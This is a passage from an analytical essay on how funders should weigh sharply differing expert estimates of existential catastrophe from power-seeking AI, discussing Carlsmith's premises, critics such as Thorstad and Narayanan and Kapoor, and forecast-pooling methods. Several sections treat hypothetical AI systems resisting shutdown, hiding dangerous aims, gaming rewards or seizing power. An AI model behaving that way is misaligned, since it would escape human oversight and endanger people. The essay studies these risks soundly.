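| Lifland, 30% | Garfinkel, 0.4% | 9 |
| Carlsmith, 5% | Thorstad, 0.00002% | 59 |
| Carlsmith, 5% | Garfinkel, 0.4% | 64 |
| Garfinkel, 0.4% | Thorstad, 0.00002% | 748 |

Three or nine events would not be many if they existed. The number of events needed is a serious obstacle only to telling Thorstad from the other low reviewers, or to showing that 0.4% is too high. For the other comparisons, the problem is that humanity gets only one transition to advanced AI, and nobody has a list of similar transitions. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a forecaster whose excellent record on elections gives us no reason to believe their prediction that aliens will land within a year.

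### What has become clearer since 2021

Recent events bear most on the timelines premise. The reviewers' answers ranged from Wallace's 10% to Anonymous 2's "over 99%". The fact that no one has built APS systems can't prove any of them wrong yet, because 2070 is still far off. But early success would count heavily against the low answers, because someone who said 90% would have given the event nine times the probability that Wallace did.

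The results of the XPT's AI questions point that way, since progress was faster than both groups expected. Developers now also sell systems that plan and carry out long tasks on a computer, which makes the planning part of the APS definition seem far less remote than in 2021. It is harder to say exactly when the premise comes true. Garfinkel and Carlsmith never agreed on what counts as planning, and one superforecaster gave Good Judgment two sets of answers for two definitions of strategic awareness. Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar problem with a Metaculus question on whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040. Forecasters gave this a 96% chance, but the question's definition depends on graduate exams, so a "yes" would be weak evidence of what machines can do at work.

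The next table replaces each reviewer's timelines answer with 100%, as if everyone had come to agree that APS systems will exist by 2070, and keeps their other answers unchanged. It omits Anonymous 2, who gave too few exact figures.

| Reviewer | Timelines answer | Product of original answers | Product if APS systems are certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 0.000022% | 0.000029% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 0.41% | 1.4% |
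| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 0.52% | 2.1% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 3.5% | 6.4% |
| *Carlsmith* | 65% | 5.1% | 7.9% |
| Nanda | 65% | 9.0% | 14% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 11% | 15% |
| Wallace | 10% | 1.7% | 17% |
| Lifland | 65% | 30% | 46% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 44% | 57% |
| Soares | 85% | 77% | 90% |

Wallace's estimate changes most. His 2% put him among the optimists, but his main doubt was whether anyone would build APS systems. Assuming they are built, he is more worried than Carlsmith. He gave no figure for the last premise, so his true total would be somewhat lower. Leaving Thorstad aside, the ratio of the highest product to the lowest falls from about 190 to about 67. Thorstad's product hardly changes, because he already thought APS systems were likely.

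This is only a rough guide, because the reviewers' later answers assumed that APS systems would arrive at some point before 2070. Many people would worry more about systems that arrived in 2030, with less time to prepare, than about ones that arrived in 2065.

There is much less direct evidence from events on the last three premises. No AI failure has caused close to a trillion dollars of damage. Humans have not permanently lost power, but a pessimist about 2070 need not have expected them to by 2026. If Soares's 77% came from the same risk each year over the 49 years from 2021, the chance of getting through the first five years would have been about 86%. Getting through them therefore favours Thorstad over Soares by a factor of less than 1.2, and by even less if Soares expected most of the danger later. The catastrophe premise depends largely on what people value, so it may never be tested.

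Alignment difficulty can be partly tested. Developers can check whether present systems deceive people or resist shutdown, and bad results should make anyone more worried that alignment is hard. Good results are harder to interpret, because the premise is about systems capable enough to gain real power, and a weaker system may behave well only because it would gain nothing by misbehaving.

### Whether changes of mind are a good sign

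Aschenbrenner's timelines have shortened dramatically. In 2021 he gave APS systems a 25% chance by 2070. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, written after he had worked on alignment at OpenAI, he called it strikingly plausible that AGI would arrive by 2027. The essay does not revisit Carlsmith's other premises. Even if his timelines answer rose to 100%, his other 2021 answers would give only a 2.1% chance of catastrophe, less than half of Carlsmith's original figure. Reading the essay as a sign that he had joined the pessimists about catastrophe would mean assuming that those other answers had changed too. He still described controlling much more intelligent systems as an unsolved problem that people can solve.

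Kokotajlo's timelines needed less revision, because his median was already 2030 when he wrote his review. In 2025 he and Lifland helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems overtake human researchers within about two years.

A single reversal as large as Aschenbrenner's is compatible with good calibration, so it doesn't prove that his original number was worthless. People should change their estimates when they learn something, and a calibrated forecaster will sometimes change them a lot. One who starts at 25% can reach 90% at most 28% of the time, for the same reason that limits how often someone who starts at 5% can reach Soares's figure. It would be more worrying if many people made such revisions in the same direction, because that would suggest they had all underrated the same evidence. XPT participants gave low probabilities to recent AI advances, which hints at this, at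 least for the speed of AI progress.

It also helps if the change follows news that bears on the premise in question. Aschenbrenner's does, since language models improved enormously between 2021 and 2024. So does the change among the concerned participants who grew less worried as governments began to pay attention. Carlsmith's move from 5% to above 10% in May 2022 is harder to judge. A calibrated person at 5% can reach 10% up to half the time, so the doubling is not suspicious in itself. But he gave only a new overall estimate, so nobody can match the increase to particular evidence or rule out that it was partly a change of mood.

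The superforecasters' revisions look less orderly. Between September 2022 and May 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, their medians rose for the first three premises and fell for the last three. The product of the six medians fell by a factor of about four, from 0.9% to 0.2%, while the median overall estimate rose by a factor of about three, from 0.3% to 1%. A funder who wanted to know whether the superforecasters had become more worried would therefore get opposite answers from the two figures. This doesn't prove that any individual was inconsistent, because the group had changed in the meantime and a product of medians need not match anyone's own answers.

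## The case against basing spending on such estimates, and the replies

Since a funder can't use the available checks to determine which reviewers to believe, perhaps it should ignore all of their estimates. Several critics take a similar position on AI risk estimates in general. Some of their arguments depend on forecasters disagreeing, but others would be just as strong if all twelve reviewers had estimated 5%.

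### What a government would have to explain

Narayanan and Kapoor, who both work at Princeton, object to governments acting on such numbers. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A government that restricts people's freedom or imposes costs on them owes them a justification, and it can't rest that justification on controversial beliefs that reasonable people may reject.
2. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: with records of similar events, with a reliable theory of how the event would happen, or with a history of accurate forecasts on comparable questions.
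3. Nobody has any of these for existential risk from AI.
4. So governments should not base policy on these probabilities.

Car insurers estimate risk from good records of past accidents among similar drivers, and picking a different set of drivers might change an estimate by about 20%. People have looked for similar cases for AI too, such as animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

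Theory can make up for missing records, as it does for asteroids. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can estimate from them how often larger ones happen. Nuclear test data and basic physics then give a rough idea of how big an impact would darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. For AI, some researchers estimate the computing power a human-level system would need by assuming it must do about as many calculations as a brain. That assumption is much shakier than those behind the asteroid estimates, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of the system.

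Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the lack of similar cases is a matter of degree. They also think people can usefully forecast AI milestones, such as test scores or effects on jobs. Their objection is therefore weaker against the timelines premise than against the disempowerment premise. But a funder who multiplies the probabilities of all six premises gets an overall estimate that is only as well supported as the weakest of them, even if the forecast of when APS systems will arrive is good.

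They call subjective probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers" and complain that such estimates let forecasters avoid explaining themselves. This is not entirely fair to Carlsmith's reviewers, several of whom wrote pages of reasons. However, the reviews mostly don't show how to get from the reasons to the number. Garfinkel explained why he doubted that alignment would be very difficult, but his explanation would have fit 5% or 25% as well as the 15% he gave.

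Narayanan and Kapoor's argument uses the disagreement between forecasters in two places, first as a symptom of guessing. If forecasters are guessing, it is no surprise that their estimates vary by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor take their figures from the XPT, where the upper quartile of the AI experts' estimates was at least 100 times the lower quartile of the superforecasters', and they don't mention Carlsmith's reviews. This part of the argument doesn't depend on the disagreement, because forecasters who all agreed could still be guessing.

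But their view of what governments owe the public does depend on some disagreement, because a belief is controversial only if people dispute it. Even without records or a theory, a government could defend a costly policy much more easily if every informed person put the risk at 5% than it can when one careful reader of the main argument puts it at 0.4% and another at 30%.

### Whether the argument reaches a private foundation

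Narayanan and Kapoor limit their conclusion to public policy and allow that forecasts "may be helpful to companies and other private decision makers." A foundation doesn't restrict anyone's freedom by paying for research, so it doesn't owe the public the kind of justification a government does. Their conclusion, as it stands, therefore doesn't apply to Open Philanthropy's grants.

It applies indirectly when a foundation pays for advocacy. If a grant helps persuade a government to restrict open releases of AI models (one of their examples of a costly policy), the government is not entitled to act on a hunch, even if the foundation was, because it has to justify the restriction to the companies and users who lose by it.

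Their reasons for doubting the numbers also apply no matter who uses them. If 5% is only a guess, it's a guess for a grant-maker as much as for a minister. They don't explain how such forecasts could help private decision makers despite this. Perhaps they mean that a private donor may gamble without persuading everyone else that the gamble is sensible. That's true of someone spending their own money, but a foundation that tries to do as much good as possible with each grant wants to know whether the gamble is a good one.

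They recommend that governments choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A foundation could adopt the same rule, but it would have to give up a lot. Research on stopping AI systems from seizing power is valuable mainly if they might try to, so the rule would probably favour work with other benefits, such as making AI systems more dependable for ordinary users, even if that work did less to prevent a takeover.

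A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay thought the rule was one-sided, because if we don't know how large the risk is, we should also check that a policy would be good if the risk turned out to be high. The reader pointed out that they dismiss the probabilities as unreliable but still say that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk. They promise to defend this claim in a later essay, but they have no more records of similar events to support it than Carlsmith has for his 5%.

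This reply seems right to me as far as it goes, but it doesn't rescue any particular estimate.

 It shows only that doubts about the numbers are no reason to assume that the risk is small.

### Reasons to expect the estimates to be too high

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the estimates are probably too high. People often become AI researchers because they think AI can change the world, and their colleagues reinforce that belief. In the smaller community that works on AI safety, a high estimate can signal commitment to the cause. Many forecasters are also effective altruists, so people who already worry about AI may be more likely to take up forecasting.

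Narayanan and Kapoor's remaining reason is that, under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster who gives something zero probability gets an infinitely bad score if it happens. They conclude that a forecaster with only a vague idea of the risk should report a figure from the upper part of their range. In a note, they add that the rule rewards a forecaster for reporting the mean of the range, though the median may be closer to what we would call the forecaster's true belief.

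The mean can be much higher than the median. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10%. The median is 0.1%, but the mean is 2.2%. Reporting the mean does not exaggerate the risk. If five weighted coins had those chances of landing heads and someone tossed one at random, the chance of heads would be 2.2%. A funder who wants to know how likely the catastrophe is should want the mean for the same reason. In any case, nobody was going to score Carlsmith's reviewers, so the rule gave them no reason to give higher estimates.

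In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Garfinkel described another possible source of bias. He observed that people who study existential risks tend to worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. He thinks that when you first hear about a possible threat to human survival, it can be reasonable to give it about a 10% chance of ending in existential disaster by default.

Suppose researchers start by estimating the risk from each of ten such threats at 10%. They study seven properly, and the average estimate for those seven falls to 1%. The three that nobody can study stay at 10% and now top the list, although nobody has found evidence that they are more dangerous. If the ten threats are otherwise alike, the researchers should expect that studying the last three would lower those estimates too, so they should lower them now. AI may not be like the other threats, but a funder who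 compares it with better-understood risks should ask whether it ranks first because of evidence or because nobody could rule it out.

If a bias of this kind affected all twelve reviewers equally, their estimates could agree perfectly and all be too high, and the agreement would make the mistake harder to notice.

Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk. They find those reasons less persuasive, and they think that people who want to restrict others' freedom have to defend their estimates against charges of exaggeration. But a grant-maker choosing between two uses of the same money has to consider errors in both directions, because an estimate that is too low could also lead to a bad choice.

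### Whether to stop using numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor want people to "cut the charade of quantification." They argue that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Their example is Lina Khan, who bewildered experts when, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%.

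But the misunderstanding came to light because Khan gave a number. If she had said only that she was optimistic, the experts would probably not have objected. Narayanan and Kapoor write that 15% is about a thousand times higher than anything they would be comfortable calling techno-optimist, which puts their limit at about 0.015%. That limit isn't an estimate of the risk, but they needed a number to explain what was wrong with Khan's use of the word.

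They prefer the bluntness of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, although they strongly disagree with it. The statement calls for making extinction risk from AI a global priority but gives no probability, so people who put the risk at 1% and at 50% could both sign it. If Open Philanthropy had asked its reviewers for words instead of numbers, Garfinkel and Lifland might both have called the catastrophe "possible but not likely". Their answers would still have differed 74-fold, but no one could have seen the gap or traced it to particular premises.

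A funder's spending also implies a judgement about the risk, even if the funder refuses to give a number. A foundation that spends nothing on AI risk is acting as if the risk is too small, or too hard to reduce, to compete with its other causes, while one that spends half its budget on it is acting as if the opposite is true. Declining to say what probability would change its mind only makes either foundation's decision harder to criticise.

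Still, not every stated number helps. "5%" can sound like a measurement, and a busy reader may forget that Carlsmith's own figure moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. A range with reasons would avoid most of that problem. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly say that forecasters should explain their process and evidence, and that policymakers should ignore surveys that merely add up researchers' opinions.

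Another reader of their essay raised an objection that would remain even if the estimates were better explained. To choose a policy, you need to know how much it would change the risk, and you can't learn that from an overall probability of doom. If we were sure we could deflect any asteroid, the chance of extinction by asteroid would be about zero, but we would still need to deflect them. We can at least estimate what asteroids would do if nobody intervened, but the reader thought there is no such baseline for AI, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product.

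The reader went too far in concluding that probabilities of AI catastrophe are entirely useless. If the risk is one in five million even with the precautions people are likely to take, further precautions can't reduce it by much. But even if the reviewers had all agreed on 5%, a funder still wouldn't know whether a grant would lower the risk to 4.9% or leave it unchanged.

### Thorstad's complaint about missing arguments

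Thorstad has criticised Carlsmith's report both in a blog series called *Exaggerating the Risks* and in academic papers. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad argues as follows:

1. The case for catastrophe needs a strong claim: that many kinds of intelligent agents would probably pursue some of their aims so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.
2. The leading arguments don't establish this claim.
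3. Concern on the present scale, from governments and donors, needs a correspondingly strong argument.
4. So the present scale of concern doesn't yet have the support it needs.

He explains the strong claim by comparing it with two weaker ones. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that doesn't mean he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Very few people who would rob a bank want to rule the world. Similarly, power might be useful to an AI system that wouldn't seek it at others' expense, and a system that did seek some power might stop well short of taking it from everyone.

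The distinction matters for the premise that alignment is difficult. One set of answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* summarises Carlsmith's case for this premise in two steps. First, it may be hard to give an APS system roughly the right objectives. Second, a system with the wrong objectives will probably place a high value on gaining power. The second step is essentially instrumental convergence, so it needs a better argument if Thorstad is right.

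He accepts that AI systems will often have somewhat flawed goals. An agent rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. But some flaws would be harmless, such as valuing green tea slightly too much. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to care far too little about whether it disempowered people, or care so much about something else that it disempowered them anyway.

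Thorstad doubts that flaws in capable systems will go that far. He asked GPT-4o, a language model he calls far from the best, to imagine that it was superintelligent and had to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and to say whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence against the old worry that a powerful AI system would take its instructions too literally. But it is weak evidence about what a system would do while pursuing a goal of its own, because a system can give the right answer to a moral question without acting on it. Thorstad himself lists the concern that a system with dangerous aims would have reason to hide them.

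### Counting the goals that favour power

Some researchers have tried to prove instrumental convergence mathematically. Thorstad concentrates on a 2021 result by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who define the power of a state *s* as:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × the average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*R*(*s*) is the reward the agent gets for being in the state now, *V*(*s*) is the total reward it can get from there if it acts as well as possible, and *γ* is a number below one that sets how much the agent values later rewards. The average is over the different reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves only the reward the agent can still get, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as *γ* approaches one.

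Turner and colleagues show that states with more options usually have more power. Suppose an agent can either be switched off or enter a room and choose one of two things there, and it ranks the three outcomes from best to worst. Being switched off comes first in only two of the six possible rankings. If the room offered nine things, being switched off would come first in only a tenth of the rankings. So if all possible rankings count equally, most of them favour staying on.

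Thorstad answers that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents will also tend to gather resources at others' expense, but he finds little argument for it. He then replaces the "off" state in the example with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, that the agent can never leave. Dreamland has more options than the room, so by the same reasoning most agents should go there. Either Dreamland is an easy solution to the problem, or counting options is a poor way to predict what an agent will do.

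One critic thinks counting the possible values that would lead to harm is a poor way to judge how dangerous an agent is. Suppose a man can help an old woman cross the street or rob her, and then gains the options of blackmail and murder. Most ways of rearranging his values would now make him a criminal, but he is no more dangerous than before, because his values weren't assigned at random. An AI system's values won't be either, since developers train it.

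This is a good objection to the counting argument. But it shows that a system is safe only on the assumption that training gives it roughly the values its developers want, and people who worry about alignment doubt that assumption. Thorstad thinks a capable system could learn, even from training that is far from perfect, that disempowering humanity is worse than being switched off. Soares would presumably reply that a system could learn this without caring about it.

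In the online discussion of Leonard Dung's 2024 paper *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, one contributor was also unpersuaded by comparisons with humans.

Most humans don't try to take over the world, but they mostly care about others, can't coordinate perfectly and aren't powerful enough. A unified agent with great power and no concern at all for people might well try. The contributor conceded that if the agent cared a little about people or was less unified, its behaviour would be hard to predict.

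That concession leaves room for a probability well short of certainty, which is all Carlsmith claims. Thorstad treats the premises as plain statements and asks whether anyone has established them, whereas Carlsmith assigns them probabilities, with only 40% for alignment difficulty. An estimate of 5% requires enough reason to think that the chance of catastrophic power-seeking isn't tiny, not a demonstration that it's likely. Thorstad's criticism is therefore more damaging to someone like Soares, who gives alignment difficulty 95%, than to Carlsmith.

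Thorstad's paper never uses the reviewers' disagreement as evidence. If all twelve reviewers had estimated 5% because they found the same arguments convincing, he would have the same objection to all twelve estimates. The disagreement would also be weak support for his case, since his own estimate is the main reason the spread is so wide.

### What Thorstad thinks follows for donors

Thorstad concludes from this, and from work by another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, that people who predict AI systems will seek power need to say much more about how developers build and train those systems. They have tried to make this prediction while assuming almost nothing about how the systems work.

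*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) more concretely examines the evidence on two parts of the argument, misalignment and power-seeking. For misalignment, it considers failures of the same two kinds as the tomato and key examples.

Thorstad also argues that if the case that AI threatens the long-run future is weak, then poverty, global health and climate change become relatively more attractive causes for donors. Many donors to AI safety are longtermists, who believe that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, and they often name AI as the greatest threat to that future this century.

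In an interview recorded in October 2025 for the podcast *Into AI Safety*, he said that effective altruists had moved hundreds of millions of dollars a year, if not billions, away from causes such as saving lives for about $5,000 each. Because they try to do the most good with each extra dollar, he thinks they have "a pretty high bar" for justifying the change. The host, Jacob Haimes, estimated that Open Philanthropy gave about $136 million to AI safety in 2024, out of roughly $180 million from all the philanthropic sources Haimes counted. Billions looks too high for that year, but $136 million would still save about 27,000 lives if charities could keep saving them for $5,000 each.

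This comparison, unlike a general appeal to caution, gives Thorstad a reason to put the burden of proof on AI safety. Donors already have good evidence about what some health charities achieve, and every dollar they move to AI safety gives up what it would have achieved there. But a high standard of evidence also has a drawback, because a donor who funds only what has already worked will never fund efforts to prevent something that can happen only once.

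Thorstad also has doubts about longtermism that don't depend on AI. In *#18 David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, he rejected the idea that existential risk will fall by many orders of magnitude, and stay low, if humanity gets through the present period. The value of preventing a catastrophe now depends heavily on whether the risk will fall. A civilisation that survived this century could expect about nine more if the risk stayed at 10% per century, and about 1,000 more if it fell to 0.1% and stayed there. So surviving the next few decades is worth less, in longtermist terms, if the future will always be dangerous.

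A donor can reject longtermism and still care about AI risk, because a catastrophe by 2070 could kill billions of people who are alive now or soon will be. Thorstad himself told Pierson and Gibert that by 2024 or 2025, some people were arguing that worry about AI no longer depends on longtermism.

He also told them that some of the spending has done harm. In his view, lobbying about existential risk provoked a backlash against AI regulation in general, so when a California bill failed, more immediate problems such as deepfake pornography and fraud went unregulated. Pierson was not so sure that other risks had suffered, and mentioned the number of academic jobs in AI ethics unrelated to extinction. This dispute is about what particular grants achieved, so agreeing on the size of the risk wouldn't settle it.

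### Risk, uncertainty and the ways nobody has thought of

Grossi's *What are the odds?* raises a different problem by distinguishing risk, where we know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where we don't. A casino faces risk, because it can work out how often each roulette number will come up. With AI, we can't even list all the ways things might go well or badly. The risk in Grossi's model therefore depends on how many unknown ways to survive we decide to add.

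This argument doesn't depend on reviewers disagreeing, because one person can reach very different figures by changing the list. Even if all twelve reviewers had said 5%, Grossi could still ask why they ended the list where they did.

But people may also have missed ways for things to go wrong. If there were one more route to destruction, independent of the first and just as likely, the 6.25% in Grossi's starting model would rise to about 12%. Carlsmith said he would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes his premises leave out. So unknown possibilities are a good reason to distrust any exact figure, but they don't justify preferring a low estimate.

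A funder who accepts Grossi's point could use a range of probabilities instead of a single estimate. The range might be too wide to settle every decision, but it might still settle some, so using it could be more useful than ignoring the subject.

### Three tests of confidence

The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser think confidence in an estimate depends on how good its evidence is, how widely reasonable people differ about it, and how much new information would change it. These can be judged without knowing whether the estimate is right. Narayanan and Kapoor cite them for the point that two forecasts can give the same probability and still have very different implications for a decision. For example, a 5% estimate based on thousands of past cases can justify a different decision from a 5% estimate that someone made up.

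The evidence behind the reviewers' estimates is weak overall, though it varies by premise, with a fair amount for timelines and very little for disempowerment. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI risk forecasts in general are poorly supported by evidence and differ too widely.

The reviewers' disagreement matters most directly for the range of opinion. But the test is how widely *reasonable* people differ, so a funder can't simply divide the highest estimate by the lowest. If one in five million is too confident to be reasonable, it shouldn't widen the range. Even the eight estimates between 0.1% and 50% run from 0.4% to 30%, so the reviews still fail the test, though by much less than if every estimate counted.

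The result also depends on whom the funder asks. The nine reviewers who answered every question all gave the catastrophe premise a probability between 50% and 98%, while the superforecasters' answers to the same question ranged from 0.1% to 100%. A funder who had seen only the reviews would have overestimated how much people agree about the premise.

If all twelve reviewers had said 5%, their estimates would pass the test on range but still fail the test on evidence. Agreement among people with different backgrounds would justify somewhat more confidence than the estimates deserve now. But the reviewers had all read Carlsmith's 5% before giving their own estimates, so even perfect agreement might have shown mainly that they were reluctant to stray far from his.

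New information would change the estimates for some premises more than others. Aschenbrenner's view of timelines changed a lot within three years, so a funder should expect views on that premise to keep changing. But the sceptics and worriers who argued for eight weeks hardly changed their overall estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly think little evidence could change anyone's mind about AI risk. If they are right, the estimates will stay unreliable for years, and a funder who waits for better ones may learn when APS systems will arrive without learning much about whether people can control them.

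## What the spread changes in a funding decision

Even if a funder accepts most of the criticism of these estimates, it still has to decide what to do with its money this year. The spread matters to that decision only if different estimates would lead to different choices. That depends largely on how much a grant would reduce the risk, which none of the reviewers' six premises covers.

### What funders have said about the numbers

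Carlsmith's 5% was his own estimate, not Open Philanthropy's, but another funder, the Future Fund, said it expected better answers about AI to change how it allocated hundreds of millions of dollars. In September 2022 the fund, part of the foundation of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes to anyone who could change its mind about AI. The table shows how far an entrant had to move the fund's probabilities to win.

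| Question | Starting probability | Wins $500,000 | Wins $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from losing control of AGI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | down to 7% or up to 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 2043 | 20% | down to 10% or up to 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | down to 30% | no prize |

The starting probabilities came from Nick Beckstead, who worked at the fund. He was sympathetic to Carlsmith's analysis, though he thought the total was perhaps somewhat low. He said he would probably change his view if someone convinced him that the premises deserved much higher or lower probabilities. He had found the reviews "helpful to varying degrees" but didn't think any would have won a large prize.

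The Future Fund's first question is conditional on AGI, so the best comparison is with the reviewers' estimates assuming APS systems arrive by 2070. On that assumption, Thorstad, Garfinkel, Aschenbrenner and Anonymous 1 are below 3%, Tarsney is at 6.4%, Lifland and Kokotajlo are between 35% and 75%, and Soares is at 90%. Only Nanda, Levinstein and Wallace are between 7% and 35%. The comparison isn't exact, because the fund set no deadline for the catastrophe and defined AGI by its economic effects. Still, eight of these eleven reviewers held views that would have changed the fund's plans if it had adopted them.

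But the median of the eleven is 14%, almost the same as Beckstead's 15%. A funder that relied on one reviewer would probably have changed its plans, while one that used the median would have kept them.

FTX filed for bankruptcy before the contest closed, and Beckstead wrote that the fund was now very unlikely to pay the prizes. Open Philanthropy (2023) then ran a smaller contest, with $225,000 for six winners and its own staff as judges. The judges' estimates of the chance of catastrophe, given AGI by 2070, ranged from about 5% to about 50%. Open Philanthropy was already making grants to reduce the risk despite this tenfold disagreement. An essay could win by changing a judge's central estimate or the shape of a judge's probability distribution, or by clarifying what research to do next.

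Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023) reports 135 entries. Most of the six winning essays gave reasons to worry less or to expect AGI later. Open Philanthropy also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for the XPT, which Schukraft called "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". Together with the superforecasters' review of Carlsmith's report, these awards show that Open Philanthropy paid people to argue against its views, but not that their arguments changed a grant.

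Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and said its mission was unchanged (Coefficient Giving, 2025). In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger describes "a diversified approach to AI giving" that favours work likely to be useful in many possible futures. He also admits that people who expected AGI soon had predicted recent progress much better than he had.

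Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The main reasons it gives for the urgency are that transformative AI may arrive within a few years and that new donors may soon enter the field. The document cites no probability of catastrophe.

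Neither this explanation nor the two contest announcements identifies a grant that depended on the reviews. The people who approve grants don't publish everything they consider, so the reviews may still have influenced them. But of the six premises, timelines feature most in the funder's public reasoning, and the evidence about timelines has changed most since 2021.

### Three averages of the same twelve estimates

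A funder that wants a single number has to pool the twelve estimates. It can use the arithmetic mean, the median or the geometric mean of the odds. To calculate the last, it converts each probability to odds, multiplies all twelve together, takes the twelfth root and converts the result back to a probability. The table again treats the two bounds as exact values.

| Estimates included | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
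|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 16.8% | 2.75% | 1.3% |
| Without Thorstad | 18.3% | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| Without Thorstad and Anonymous 2 | 20.1% | 6.25% | 7.4% |
| Without Soares and Kokotajlo | 5.9% | 2% | 0.45% |

The arithmetic mean of all twelve estimates is 16.8%, about 13 times the geometric mean of odds, which is 1.3%. Kokotajlo's and Soares's estimates account for 70% of the arithmetic mean, while Thorstad's has almost no effect on it. If Thorstad's estimate were a hundred times higher, the arithmetic mean would still be 16.8%, but the geometric mean of odds would rise to 1.9%. A single estimate of exactly zero, which some superforecasters gave in the XPT, would make the geometric mean zero regardless of the others.

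The better choice depends on why the reviewers disagree. If each has a different theory of how the world works, and the funder thinks each theory is equally likely to be right, then the arithmetic mean of their estimates gives the chance of catastrophe, as it did for the weighted coins.

But if the reviewers are all reading the same evidence, and each gets the odds wrong by some random factor, the geometric mean cancels the errors better. It also handles new evidence consistently, because a discovery that doubles every reviewer's odds also doubles the pooled odds. Its defenders cite two large comparisons in which it beat both the arithmetic mean and the median. Those comparisons used questions that people could later score, so they are weaker evidence about how to treat a one-in-five-million answer to a question about 2070.

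The reviews fit the first description at least partly, since several reviewers were more hopeful or more worried than Carlsmith across the whole argument. That is a reason to use the arithmetic mean, but not a reason to weight the reviewers equally. A funder might find Soares's theory interesting but doubt that it deserves as much as one-twelfth of the weight. If the funder gave Soares and Kokotajlo 1% of the weight each and divided the rest equally among the other ten, the weighted mean would be 7.2%.

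### Whether low-risk worlds are more likely

Alex Bates, whose background is in health economics, thinks people who multiply their best guesses miss something important. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, which won $25,000 in Open Philanthropy's contest, Bates estimated the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, assuming that someone builds it. The method works like this:

1. Ask 42 people interested in AI risk to give a probability for each step of an argument adapted from Carlsmith's.
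2. Pick one person's answer to the first step at random, then pick an answer to the second step at random, which will usually come from someone else, and so on.
3. Multiply the chosen answers to get the risk in one possible world.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times.

Multiplying the survey's average answers gives 18.7%. The 5,000 simulated risks have an arithmetic mean of 9.65%, but their geometric mean of odds, which Bates used as the headline figure, is 1.6%. About half of the simulated worlds have a risk below 3%, and about one in twenty has a risk of 50% or more.

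The results are so lopsided because one very low answer makes the product very low, as Thorstad's did, and no high answer can make up for it. Bates took the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no alien civilisations. They pointed out that the average number of civilisations across all the possibilities can be large even if there is a good chance we are alone.

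Several readers objected that 1.6% isn't the probability a funder should act on. In 7.6% of the simulated worlds, the risk is above 35%. Those worlds alone add at least 2.7 percentage points (7.6% of 35%) to the overall chance of catastrophe, so a total of 1.6% is too low for a funder who believes the simulation.

One reader made the same point with a bet. You toss two coins and win if both land heads. The first is fair, and the second is weighted to land heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal probability. Your chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, and the arithmetic mean is 25%. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. If you gain $80 when you win and lose $20 otherwise, you will make $5 on average. Someone who used the 9% figure would expect to lose about $11 on average and would turn the bet down.

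This reply seems correct. Experts' forecasts are evidence, and a funder may have good reason to combine them with a geometric mean. But once the funder has decided how likely each possible level of risk is, it should bet according to the arithmetic mean. The choice would have mattered under the Future Fund's rules, because the geometric mean of 1.6% is low enough for the $1.5 million prize, while the arithmetic mean of 9.65% is too high for any of the threshold prizes. Bates replied that either average was defensible as a summary and that the essay's main point was about the distribution.

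Another problem with random mixing, which Bates acknowledged, is that it treats a person's answer to one step as independent of their answers to the others. Applied to the nine reviewers who answered all six of Carlsmith's questions, the method would pair Thorstad's answer on alignment with Kokotajlo's answer on disempowerment as often as with Thorstad's own. The arithmetic mean of the nine reviewers' own products is 11.2%, but it falls to 5.6% if we mix their answers in every possible way. Bates reported a similar drop for the survey, from about 17.3% to 9.65%.

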